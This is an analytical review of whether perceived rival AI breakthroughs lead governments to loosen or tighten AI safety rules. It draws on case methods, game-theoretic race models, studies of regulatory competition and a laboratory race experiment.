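# Do perceived competitor breakthroughs loosen or tighten national AI safety regulation?

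## The claim that races cost safety, and how to test it

AI safety regulation is the set of rules governments use to try to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, such as requirements to test a system before release, hold a license, report incidents, or pay for damage. Governments, above all those of the United States and China, also compete for the economic and military benefits of AI. A common claim in AI policy is that this competition weakens safety rules, because when a country believes a rival has leapt ahead, its government drops safety requirements to catch up. The idea is older than modern AI. Such a shock is popularly called a "Sputnik moment", after the satellite the Soviet Union launched in October 1957.

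### Two opposite chains of cause and effect

The claim is that when a rival appears to leap ahead, leaders fear losing, start to see safety rules as slowing them down, and then cut the rules. If the rival's leaders reason the same way, the result is a race to the bottom, in which each government lowers its standards in turn for fear of falling behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if they find lagging behind a rival unacceptable. Its evidence about the present is more modest than this forecast. It reports that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, likewise reports that people often raise this objection to calls to slow AI development.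 These reports show that people make the argument, but not whether it changes the rules.

Any of the links can break. Leaders may ignore the shock, or they may respond by funding research and leave the rules alone. Unlike the others, the link between safety rules and speed requires only that leaders believe in it. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and considers it false, but it can still lead them to change the law.

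A rival's breakthrough could also lead governments to tighten their control over AI. Officials who see what the new system can do may come to fear the technology as well as the rival, or decide that it matters too much to leave to private firms. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the US government may seek greater control over AI development as it becomes more aware of the security implications. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes a broader claim, that governments have taken authority over the national security uses of every dual-use technology (one with civilian and military uses) that materially altered state power. Nuclear technology began inside a wartime government program. Private firms built the telephone networks, but governments later regulated them and required access for security purposes.

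Competition might also improve safety without government intervention. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) observes that safety is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat as a sideshow as the race accelerates. This concerns companies more than regulators, but it is hard to reconcile with a pure trade-off between speed and safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that expectations about competitors may encourage earlier deployment and less evaluation, but notes that liability, coordination and the commercial benefits of reliable systems can alter the outcome. It concludes that the effect of competition has to be established in each setting. That seems right, particularly since competition could lead the same government to loosen some rules and tighten others at the same time.

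### What counts as a perceived breakthrough

A perceived breakthrough is a sudden, public event that makes a government believe, rightly or wrongly, that a rival has gained ground or narrowed the gap in a technology. The standard AI example is the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025. Yet *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that independent assessments still placed leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones in mid-2026. The term "Sputnik moment" describes a reaction in the country that feels overtaken, and its rival may see the same events differently. People's Daily Online, the website of the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, objects in *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) that Western analysts with a "Cold War mentality" have rushed to cast China's advances as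 a new Sputnik moment.

Accidents differ from competitor breakthroughs because they make harm visible, which can create pressure for tighter rules even without a rival. Birkland's *After Disaster* studies earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events", sudden disasters that draw the attention of citizens and policymakers to a problem and often lead them to press for solutions. If a foreign company's impressive new model also disables a hospital network, stricter rules the following month are very weak evidence about the effect of rivalry, because the accident alone could explain them.

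A breakthrough by a country's own developers is a useful comparison because it can also alarm the government about what the technology does, without raising fears about who has it. If rules tighten as much after a domestic breakthrough as after a foreign one, officials are probably reacting mainly to the capability rather than to its foreign origin.

Slow competitive pressure, such as years of shrinking market share, has no date, so an analyst can't cleanly compare regulation before and after it. But some technological changes that seem sudden also tend to build over time, as Birkland (2019) notes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*. He also concedes that nobody can know how "focal" an event was until its effects appear, and in his own work he looked for them over the following two years. In a test of whether races reduce safety, an analyst who recognizes a breakthrough only when policy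 followed it has assumed that breakthroughs affect policy. The evidence that a government felt overtaken therefore has to come from what its officials said and asked in the days after the event, not from later changes to the rules.

### Stringency and three kinds of rule

Stringency means how much a rule demands, of whom, and how firmly the authorities enforce it. For environmental policy, the OECD publishes a stringency index that scores 40 countries from 0 to 6 on 13 policy instruments for the years 1990 to 2020. According to UNCTAD's *Environmental Policy Stringency Index* page, the index defines stringency as the explicit or implicit price that policies put on polluting. A duty to test an AI model has no such obvious price. It can also become stricter in one respect and looser in another, as when a government requires more tests but applies them to a third as many firms.

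Prabhakar and colleagues' framework, which covers seven countries and the European Union, is closer to what is needed for AI. It records legal force separately from content, because a government can ask for the same behavior in nonbinding advice or in a binding law. But it scores only written policy and does not estimate enforcement, so enforcement could weaken without lowering a government's score.

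A single score would mix three kinds of regulation, each of which changes in different ways in response to a rival. Domestic safety rules make a country's own developers prevent harm, through testing, licensing, reporting and liability. Rival-directed controls keep technology from a rival or keep the rival's products out, through export controls, investment screening and bans. State control of release lets the government inspect, delay or withdraw a domestic developer's product, usually on security grounds.

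In an invented case, Norland requires every developer of a frontier model (an AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time) to give outside testers ninety days with the model before release. Then a company in Sudria, Norland's rival, publishes an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that matches Norland's best. Within a year, Norland's parliament cuts the testing period to thirty days. The trade ministry stops chip sales to Sudria and bars the Sudrian model from government offices. A new law lets the security service delay any domestic release for up to sixty days if the model looks useful for breaking into computer networks.

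Norland has loosened its domestic safety rules and tightened both its rival-directed controls and its state control of release. Someone who counts AI laws will report a crackdown, while someone who reads only the testing law will report that Norland sacrificed safety to the race. A Norland developer may still wait ninety days to release a model, but sixty of them now depend on a security official's judgment instead of a published set of tests. The security hold might well prevent some harm, but it would not replace the testing law, because a security service looking for hacking tools has no particular reason to check whether the model gives dangerous medical advice.

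### How rules loosen

Repeal is the easiest form of loosening to see. In January 2025 the US government revoked Executive Order 14110, which had directed federal action on AI safety and security. A delay keeps the law but changes its dates, as the European Union did when Regulation 2026/1744 revised the schedule for several duties on high-risk AI systems. An exemption narrows the group that must obey a rule. Preemption, in which a national law or order blocks states or provinces from making their own rules, loosens regulation when nothing equally strict replaces them. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Abiri notes that its proponents warned of losing the AI arms race to China without it.

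Weak enforcement is harder to spot. In *Many faces of dismantling*, Pollex and Lenschow (2019) use EU environmental policy to show that non-legislative acts that few people read can change a law's actual impact after the legislature passes it. In *Policy dismantling at EU level*, Gravey and Jordan review research finding that American presidents have used budget cuts and political appointments to weaken environmental policies without the support of Congress.

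Gravey and Jordan also borrow a scheme that sorts such cuts by whether politicians actively decide on them and whether they want them noticed. Two of its categories matter for AI. In dismantling "by default", officials leave a rule alone while conditions change around it. For example, a law that covers models above a certain amount of training computation will cover fewer of the capable ones if developers find other ways to improve them. In "symbolic" dismantling, politicians loudly promise cuts that they do not make. Gravey and Jordan traced EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016 and found many demands for dismantling but little of it, and some of the rules that politicians targeted became stricter. Political promises to cut regulation are therefore poor evidence that it has been cut.

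One episode in their history points to the least visible form of loosening, in which a government never adopts a rule it had planned. In 1992 Britain invited the President of the European Commission to list measures to cut. His list contained 20 proposals for new legislation and no existing law. Dropping a proposal is politically easy and leaves little record, since there is no repeal, often no vote, and sometimes no date.

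*Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) finds that policy research focuses heavily on what governments do and neglects what they leave undone. It distinguishes five types of inaction: calculated, ideological, imposed by powerful opponents, reluctant for want of tools or money, and inadvertent. Only some of these would support the claim about races, most obviously the calculated kind, where leaders hold back a safety bill to protect their country's position. From outside, a bill that died for that reason looks the same as one that died because the ministry had too few lawyers. An analyst also needs grounds for saying that the bill could have passed. McConnell and 't Hart propose a "possibility principle", which counts inaction only where another course was realistic. In practice, that means looking for a published draft, a consultation or a promised date that the government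 missed.

### Three checks

A rule that changed after a shock may have changed because of it, or for some other reason. Three checks help to separate the two:

1. Did the rule change after the shock?
2. Did decision-makers give the shock as their reason?
3. Can one rule out other causes?

These tests are a simple version of what political scientists call process tracing. According to James Mahoney, this method helps establish that an initial event happened, that an outcome happened, and that the event caused the outcome. Its tests differ in strength. An explanation must pass what BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, calls a hoop test to remain under consideration. A straw-in-the-wind test gives an explanation weak support but doesn't settle whether it is correct.

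If the government had already settled on the change before the rival's announcement, the announcement did not cause it, though it may have sped it up. A change decided after the announcement could still have had other causes, so timing alone proves little. Stated reasons are usually weak evidence too. Birkland argues that large events become symbols, and that participants in a debate give them whatever meaning serves their policy goals. A minister who has wanted to repeal a testing law for years will readily cite the rival's new model. Not mentioning the rival is also ambiguous, because politicians who expect blame for weakening a safety rule have a motive to hide their reasons. Private records made before the decision would be much stronger evidence than speeches made after it.

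Ruling out other causes is the hardest of the three. The first is elections, because a new government may have chosen its policy before taking office. The US government revoked Executive Order 14110 in the same month that a new administration took office and DeepSeek released R1, so the timing alone doesn't show which of the two led to the revocation. Recessions are another possible cause. *Policy Dismantling* (Jordan, Bauer and Green-Pedersen, 2013) describes cutting or removing policies that date from better times as one way politicians respond to austerity. Accidents mostly push toward stricter rules, so an accident soon after a rival's breakthrough could hide any loosening the breakthrough caused.

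Lobbying is hard to classify because it can be either a rival explanation or a link in the causal chain. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) wrote that race dynamics contribute directly to increased lobbying for deregulation. If companies start asking for an exemption because of the shock, and get it, the shock has affected regulation through their lobbying. If they had already been asking for the same exemption for three years and only changed their justification, their influence may explain the result without the shock. The test is whether the request, or the government's response to it, changed after the event. Often several causes act together. Chatham House attributes the EU's retreat on technology regulation partly to industry pressure and partly to fear of an American backlash, neither of which is fear of falling behind China.

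### Why the famous cases mislead

Even a case that passes all three checks shows only that a shock can have the effect, not how often it does. The cases that come to mind are a biased sample for estimating that frequency, because people rarely remember foreign advances that provoked no reaction. Sputnik, for example, is famous because of how the United States reacted to it.

Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, shows how badly this can distort a conclusion. Several scholars had argued, mostly from fast-growing countries such as South Korea and Taiwan, that repressing labor helps poor countries grow. Among the East Asian countries in Geddes's data, differences in repression statistically accounted for 56 percent of the variation in growth. In a much wider set of developing countries, the figure fell to 7 percent, and more repression was associated with slightly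 slower growth.

Her next example is closer to races, since it concerns how states respond to outside threats. The sociologist Theda Skocpol argued from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions that foreign military pressure helps set off revolutions. Geddes looked at Latin American countries with the social structure that Skocpol's theory requires, and counted as a threat only a lost war that brought invasion or loss of territory. She found seven such defeats with no revolution in the next twenty years, and one, Bolivia's in 1935, that fits the theory. Mexico and Nicaragua had revolutions without a recent defeat. Geddes does not regard this as a refutation, because her cases were not a random sample either and her measure of threat was crude. But studying only countries that had revolutions would not have revealed the seven defeats that led to none.

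Both chains are easy to support by choosing cases that fit. Someone who collects safety rules that governments cut during races will find some. The general rule in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* has the opposite bias, because it covers only technologies that materially altered state power, and these are easiest to recognize once the state has taken control of them. A fairer sample would start with the shocks. People's Daily Online lists Chinese breakthroughs in aerospace, quantum communications, 5G, hypersonic systems and AI. For each, one could ask whether any government felt overtaken and what then happened to its safety rules, including the times when nothing did. The possibility principle applies here too, because a country with no safety rules, and none in preparation, had nothing to loosen. How broad a set of cases to compare is still a judgment call, and *Insights and Pitfalls*,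 a methodological article on selection bias in case studies, treats the choice of comparison cases as crucial to deciding whether a study is biased.

A study's end date can also bias its conclusions. Geddes gives the example of the economist Albert Hirschman, who ended a history of Chilean inflation in 1961, after two unusually calm years, and concluded that competing groups would learn to stop pushing prices up. They did not stop in the following decade. Any study of AI rules that ends in 2026 runs the same risk, because some of the duties that governments have postponed have yet to take effect.

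## Models of races and statistics on regulatory competition

One way to examine the claim that races reduce safety is to use game theory to work out what competitors would do if each pursued its own interest. Researchers usually look for a Nash equilibrium in these models, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The models can't show that any government has behaved this way, but they show which assumptions the claim depends on. Separate statistical research tests whether governments that compete for business undercut one another's rules.

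### The basic race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that much of the later work builds on. Their report, which became a journal article in 2016, describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI:

1. Chance gives each team a fixed level of capability.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
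3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus a number called enmity. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

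Suppose that Team A has a capability of 1.0 and Team B has 0.2, that both know this, and that enmity is 1. B can win only with a safety level more than 0.8 below A's. If A starts at complete safety, B gains by dropping its safety to just under 0.2, since a slim chance of success is better than none. A then trims its own safety slightly, and B has to cut again. The undercutting stops when A's safety reaches 0.8, because B then can't win even with no precautions. A wins the race, with a 20 percent chance of disaster.

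If B's capability is instead 0.9, B needs to keep its safety level only 0.1 below A's, so they undercut each other until A's safety level falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster reaches 90 percent. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 80 percent with the narrow lead and zero with the wide one, because B would rather see A succeed safely than take a large risk to win.

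If A believed that it led by 0.8 and then learned that its lead was only 0.1, it would cut its safety level from 0.8 to 0.1, which fits the popular claim about Sputnik moments. The same model can also produce the opposite result. Two equally capable teams with enmity at 1 take no precautions. If one of them leaps 0.8 ahead, the chance of disaster falls from 100 percent to 20 percent, because the other can no longer win by cutting corners. Caution therefore falls when a breakthrough lets a rival catch up and rises when it puts the rival out of reach. Strictly, this compares two separate races, because the model fixes capabilities and each team chooses only once.

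Armstrong and colleagues also examine how the teams' knowledge of capabilities affects the risk of disaster. For two teams with enmity at 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 2, the model gives no chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, 33 percent if each team knows only its own, and 42 percent if both teams know both. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but weak teams seldom win unless their rivals are weak too. When capabilities are public, a strong leader also takes risks if it sees another team close behind. Public knowledge is safer than private knowledge in some cases, however. With enmity at 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.4, the chance of disaster is 73 percent with public knowledge and 82 percent with private knowledge.

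### When laggards gamble

In that model the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck and makes the players two states developing a dangerous military technology. Luck matters less when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. A state with a performance lead of 0.1 has a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a more than 99 percent chance when it is 50.

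News about a rival's capabilities makes states compete less if it shows they are far apart, and cut safety sharply if it shows they are close. Which effect is larger on average depends on decisiveness. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Early in a technology's development, when nobody knows what effort will achieve, a state has little reason to trade safety for speed, whatever it learns about its rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States then increased its funding drastically.

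One of the article's historical cases involves a largely imaginary breakthrough. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The American reaction fits the model, in which a state takes more risk when it thinks it is weak and can't check its rival's strength. However, the article shows only that the United States built missiles quickly, not that it lowered its safety standards to do so. It also doesn't show that safety standards fell in the space race, which it classes as high-risk.

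The prediction changes further in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), where each state can deploy a technology now or wait to understand it better. If hostility is only moderate, or the lagging state has little capability, that state holds back unless it catches up. If hostility is high and the lagging state is fairly capable, it deploys what it already has despite the risk. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, whereas in the basic model close races are the most dangerous.

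A country that catches up gains understanding as well as power. In one numerical example from Stafford and colleagues, a laggard that deploys its best available version runs an 11 percent risk of disaster. Once it has caught up, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 percent risk. A rival's breakthrough is therefore most dangerous when it leaves a hostile country behind but still in contention, and a country that falls too far behind tends to give up. The leader may also take more risk to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. These results describe the least risky equilibrium the model allows, so the risk from real rivals could be higher.

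The two models with states as players thus make different predictions about close races. If a government mainly fears that a rival is about to catch up in AI, the basic model predicts less caution. If the rival already leads, the government's caution depends on whether it thinks a hurried system could still win.

### When rivals hold back

Three models from 2026 examine companies and what might keep them from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put more weight on speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching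 AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

By this logic, a breakthrough that reveals a new competitor should make firms less cautious, because the race now has one more firm. They should become more cautious if a rival credibly commits to going slowly. Governments often respond to foreign advances by giving domestic developers more money or computing power. In the model, extra resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that they raise the risk of catastrophe on one side of the critical number of firms and lower it on the other. According to the University of Chicago, firms in a market with few competitors may spend enough of the extra resources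 on safety to make the outcome safer.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing safety research or institutional readiness, advances steadily but more slowly than the firms' top speed. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk rises or stays the same as that firm moves further past it. Each firm can race or "pace" by keeping level with the threshold.

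What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, a number that summarizes how much the danger reduces the value of racing from the threshold. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. The model then has two cutoffs:

- Below 0.5, the danger is too small to sustain lasting restraint, and racing is an equilibrium.
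- From 0.5 to 1, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of circumstances is not.

In the middle range, a firm's choice to race can depend on what it expects its rival to do. In one example, the hazard is 0.9 and a firm has a small lead. If it expects its rival to race forever, it races, because racing earns 0.3448 per unit of current profit and slowing until the rival catches up earns 0.3396. With the same technology and lead, it slows down if it expects the rival to pace after catching up.

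In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news of a rival's advance has no effect on caution when the hazard is low and both firms are already racing at full speed. When the hazard is moderate, the news can end pacing, because the strategy that sustains pacing requires a firm to race once it discovers that its rival has started racing. The model also covers advances that stay hidden inside a company until it deploys them. A longer delay before deployment lets a firm that races secretly build a bigger lead before its rival notices, so at moderate hazard pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. When the hazard is high, pacing can survive any delay. A sudden foreign breakthrough may therefore weaken restraint more than the same progress made in public, since it also reveals that the rival was not holding back.

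In this model's pacing equilibrium, the follower goes at full speed until it catches up with the leader. Both firms then slow down together, provided they have not gone too far beyond what safety research can handle.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) focuses on the prize for finishing first. In its model, three labs each devote a fixed share of their computing power to research that makes AI more capable. Each lab gains from arriving early but counts only part of the danger its speed creates for everyone. In the main scenario, competing labs get through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to maximize their joint payoff would extend that stage to 69 months and cut the chance to 6 percent. The 75 percent is an input taken from a forecasting group's scenario, so the comparison between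 competition and the common rule is more informative than either figure. With an input of 25 percent, the common rule reduces the risk to about 4 percent.

In Gan's model, a rival's acceleration can make a lab speed up or slow down. Among three similar labs, a slightly faster rival makes a lab speed up if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps regardless of who wins, and slow down if it is worth less than that. In the main scenario, the prize is exactly three times that amount. With only two labs, the same formula implies that any prize makes them speed up together, which is closer to how people usually describe the United States and China. But each lab in the model chooses one research share and keeps to it, so it can't react to news that a rival has moved ahead. Gan lists observable leads among the things that could change the results.

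In the model, if one lab cuts its research share from 50 percent to almost nothing, its rivals cut theirs only to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three labs would achieve.

### From developers to governments

In nearly all of these models, the players who choose the precautions also build the technology. Companies decide how fast to go and how much to spend on safety, with no regulator to stop them. In the work of Emery-Xu, Stafford and their colleagues, the players are states, but they choose how carefully to develop and deploy their own technology rather than write rules for private firms. An analysis by RAND, the American research organization, also models competition between countries, but the choice is whether to accelerate AGI.

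By the models' logic, a government should be more cautious than its companies after the same news. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to hold back if they also counted the harm to society, and a government presumably counts more of that harm. A government can also bind all its domestic developers at once, which removes the contest among them. But it can't bind a foreign rival in the same way, and Gan's model leaves out foreign competition. A government that fears a foreign lead still faces a two-player race between its national industry and the foreign rival.

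Another assumption in the models is that a disaster harms both sides, whereas many safety rules address harm at home, such as harm from a faulty medical AI system. But Stafford and colleagues find that their main results still hold when a disaster mainly hurts the state that caused it.

A safety rule may also reduce risk less than it appears to, because developers can respond by going faster. In Gan's model, when every lab must raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs also raise the share used for research from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. In Gan's analysis, the White House accord of September 2026 has the same weakness because it audits safety without limiting speed. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, making a technology somewhat safer can even increase the total risk, because states may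 then use a version they would otherwise have left alone. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidizing safety-conscious developers does not reliably promote safety when they are not much more careful than their competitors.

The models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu and Stafford also leave out rival-directed controls such as limits on chip exports, but their results suggest what such controls might do. In the basic model, a wider lead allows the leader to be safer, so a government that sets its rival back has less reason to loosen its own rules. In the model of Stafford and colleagues, the same policy could turn an equal competitor into a laggard that takes bigger risks. Both predictions assume that officials follow equilibrium strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people actually behave in a simulated AI race in the laboratory.

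### Do governments undercut each other?

Statistical research on races to the bottom studies governments directly, though usually as they compete for investment. The theory is that American states relax environmental regulation to attract businesses that could locate elsewhere. If so, a state should relax enforcement when its competitors are laxer than it is, but not respond when they are stricter. This asymmetry helps to distinguish undercutting from states copying one another, which would move enforcement both up and down.

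*Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement* (Konisky, 2007) used annual records of how states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste from 1985 to 2000. It tested whether each state's enforcement responded to enforcement in the states it competes with for investment. According to the abstract, as quoted by the political science site Good Authority, states did respond to their competitors, but not in the lopsided way expected in a race to the bottom. For years this was a good reason to doubt that such a race was happening.

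A newer study, Konisky and Woods's *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, has weakened that reason. It examined 35 years of state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution, and found robust evidence of the lopsided pattern. For surface mining, the effect was stronger under Republican presidents. The two studies cover different periods and programs, so the newer one doesn't prove the older one wrong about water or waste. But it covers more than twice as many years and shares an author with the earlier study, so it would now be a mistake to treat the 2007 result as conclusive. The lopsided pattern shows the direction in which states push one another, but doesn't by itself show how far protection fell.

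Officials' attitudes are consistent with this kind of competition. *Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument*, which uses a survey of state environmental managers, finds that regulators are sensitive to how their decisions affect industry. The theory requires that sensitivity, but a regulator could have it without ever loosening rules in response to a competitor.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) used data on 135 countries from 1985 to 2002 to estimate how each country's labor standards respond to standards elsewhere. When other countries cut their standards, a country tended to cut its own. The link was stronger for labor practices than for labor laws, so a study that compared only laws would have missed much of it.

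Competition can also raise standards. In *Trading Up* (1995), David Vogel called this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Carmakers that wanted to sell in California had to meet its limits, other states gained the right to adopt them, and national standards later moved toward them. The effect depends on a large market whose government can bar products that don't comply. Companies that already meet the strict rule may then want it to apply to their competitors. Vogel relies on case studies, which show how the mechanism works but not how often it outweighs the pressure to lower standards.

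Aviation is the closest of these subjects to AI safety. Hunt (2020) interviewed experts about how competitive pressure had affected aviation's use of AI, and found little evidence of a race to the bottom and some evidence of a long, slow race to the top. Aviation regulators demand extensive proof of safety before they approve new technology, and crashes are public and expensive for the whole industry. Hunt's study is therefore better evidence that strong existing rules can withstand competition than that AI developers would be as careful without them. Aviation is also a favorable case because its safety record is unusually good, which is the selection problem Geddes described.

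All of this research measures gradual competition. Annual enforcement data can show states drifting together over decades, but are poorly suited to showing what a government does in the months after a surprise. States in Konisky's study also react to their competitors' rules, because a company might move to wherever the rules are weakest, whereas a government that fears a technological breakthrough reacts to its rival's capability and may loosen its own rules even if the rival's are stricter.

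## Laboratory experiments with simulated AI races

Experiments can test whether people behave as the race models assume when going faster means taking more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports the most direct test so far, an online game in which pairs of strangers raced to develop a technology.

### The race game

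Two players each took the role of a company and, in every round, simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more in each round, whatever the rival did. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

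At the end, only players who won or tied risked a "setback", which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. After each round, the players could see each other's choice, earnings, accumulated risk and position.

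### What went with Unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and they expected a person's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to be related to Unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. People chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups, and their choices among the gambles had no significant relationship to how they raced.

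The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its members chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference from the other groups is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and risk appetite. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the simple comparison also reflects any differences between nationalities.

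The study's other findings are exploratory. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns after their predictions had failed, which makes it easier to mistake chance for a real effect. Their regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on.

The rival's previous move was the most reliable predictor in these regressions. In the fullest one, the coefficient for a previous Unsafe choice by the rival is 0.607 (p = 0.002, meaning that a link at least this strong would appear in about two of every thousand samples if there were no real one). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were therefore 1.83 times as high (*e* to the power 0.607) if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. That would raise a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to 65 percent.

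The same link is weaker in the preregistered type of regression (odds ratio about 1.33, p = 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold). That regression accounts for each pair's general level of Unsafe play, which leaves less for the rival's last move to explain. Copying is still the best-supported result, but it is a correlation. Every choice depends on the whole history of the race, so the regressions can't isolate the effect of a single move by the rival.

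People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. Once the regression accounts for the moves in between, this link is only marginally significant.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player one step behind had about 34 percent higher odds of choosing Unsafe. This difference is significant in the full regression, which includes the player's first move (p = 0.048), but not in the regression without it (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the pattern reversed, and those ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again.

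The popular claim about Sputnik moments is mostly about responses to a rival's position, such as news that it has an impressive new AI model. The experiment has better evidence for a response to a rival's conduct, such as a report that it skipped its safety tests. The experiment fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than it fits the popular claim, because in the model a rival's advance can end restraint by revealing that the rival is racing.

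### Why copying can pay

Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model, which simulates a population of 100 players who tend to imitate those who earn more and sometimes switch strategies at random. It builds on a model by Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, and has four strategies:

- Always Safe.
- Always Unsafe.
- Conditionally Safe, which opens with Safe and then copies the rival's last move.
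- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which opens with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move.

A race lasts nine rounds on average. Two players who always choose Safe expect 59 units each, from half the prize plus 1 unit a round. Two who always choose Unsafe expect 68 units each before accounting for the risk of a setback, but only 27 after accounting for it when the maximum risk is 60 percent, so both would be better off if both stayed safe. But a rival can beat a player who always chooses Safe by choosing Unsafe once and Safe from then on, which wins the race by half a step at very little risk.

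At a maximum risk of 90 percent, a player who matches a rival who always chooses Unsafe is expected to earn 6.8 units. A player who opens with Safe and then copies the rival is expected to earn about 16.6, because they finish half a step behind and only winners and tied players can suffer the setback. Losing on purpose earns more than tying here because of this peculiar rule.

| Maximum risk | Expected units each if both always choose Unsafe | Strategy the model favors when players closely follow earnings | Unsafe choices people made |
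|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.2 | Always Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 27.2 | Conditionally Antisocial Safe | 56% |
| 90% | 6.8 | Conditionally Safe | 56% |

The model offers a reason why people who don't seek risk might open aggressively and then copy their rivals. It is less convincing as an account of what the participants did. Fernández Domingos and Han chose the four strategies after seeing the data. When earnings strongly influence whom players imitate, the model predicts almost no Unsafe play at 90 percent risk, but real people chose Unsafe more than half the time. The model fits the data better only when that influence is very weak and there is more random switching. None of the four strategies responds directly to race position, so the model adds little to the evidence about falling behind.

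### Tournaments with leaders and laggards

In older experiments on tournaments, people who trail often take more risk than leaders, and in some they take more the further behind they are, though leaders gamble too. Lee and Wang (2012), in *Rational Long Shot in Dynamic Tournament with Interim Performance Feedback*, worked out when each side in a two-person contest should choose a risky tactic, and then had people play it. When the risky tactic was the right choice in theory, 71 percent of participants chose it, rising to 81 percent when it was the best choice whatever the opponent did. Men and people who liked risk leaned toward the risky tactic when they were so far ahead that both tactics were equally good. This may help explain why risk appetite predicted so little in the AI race, where the rules gave players strong reasons to prefer one move over another.

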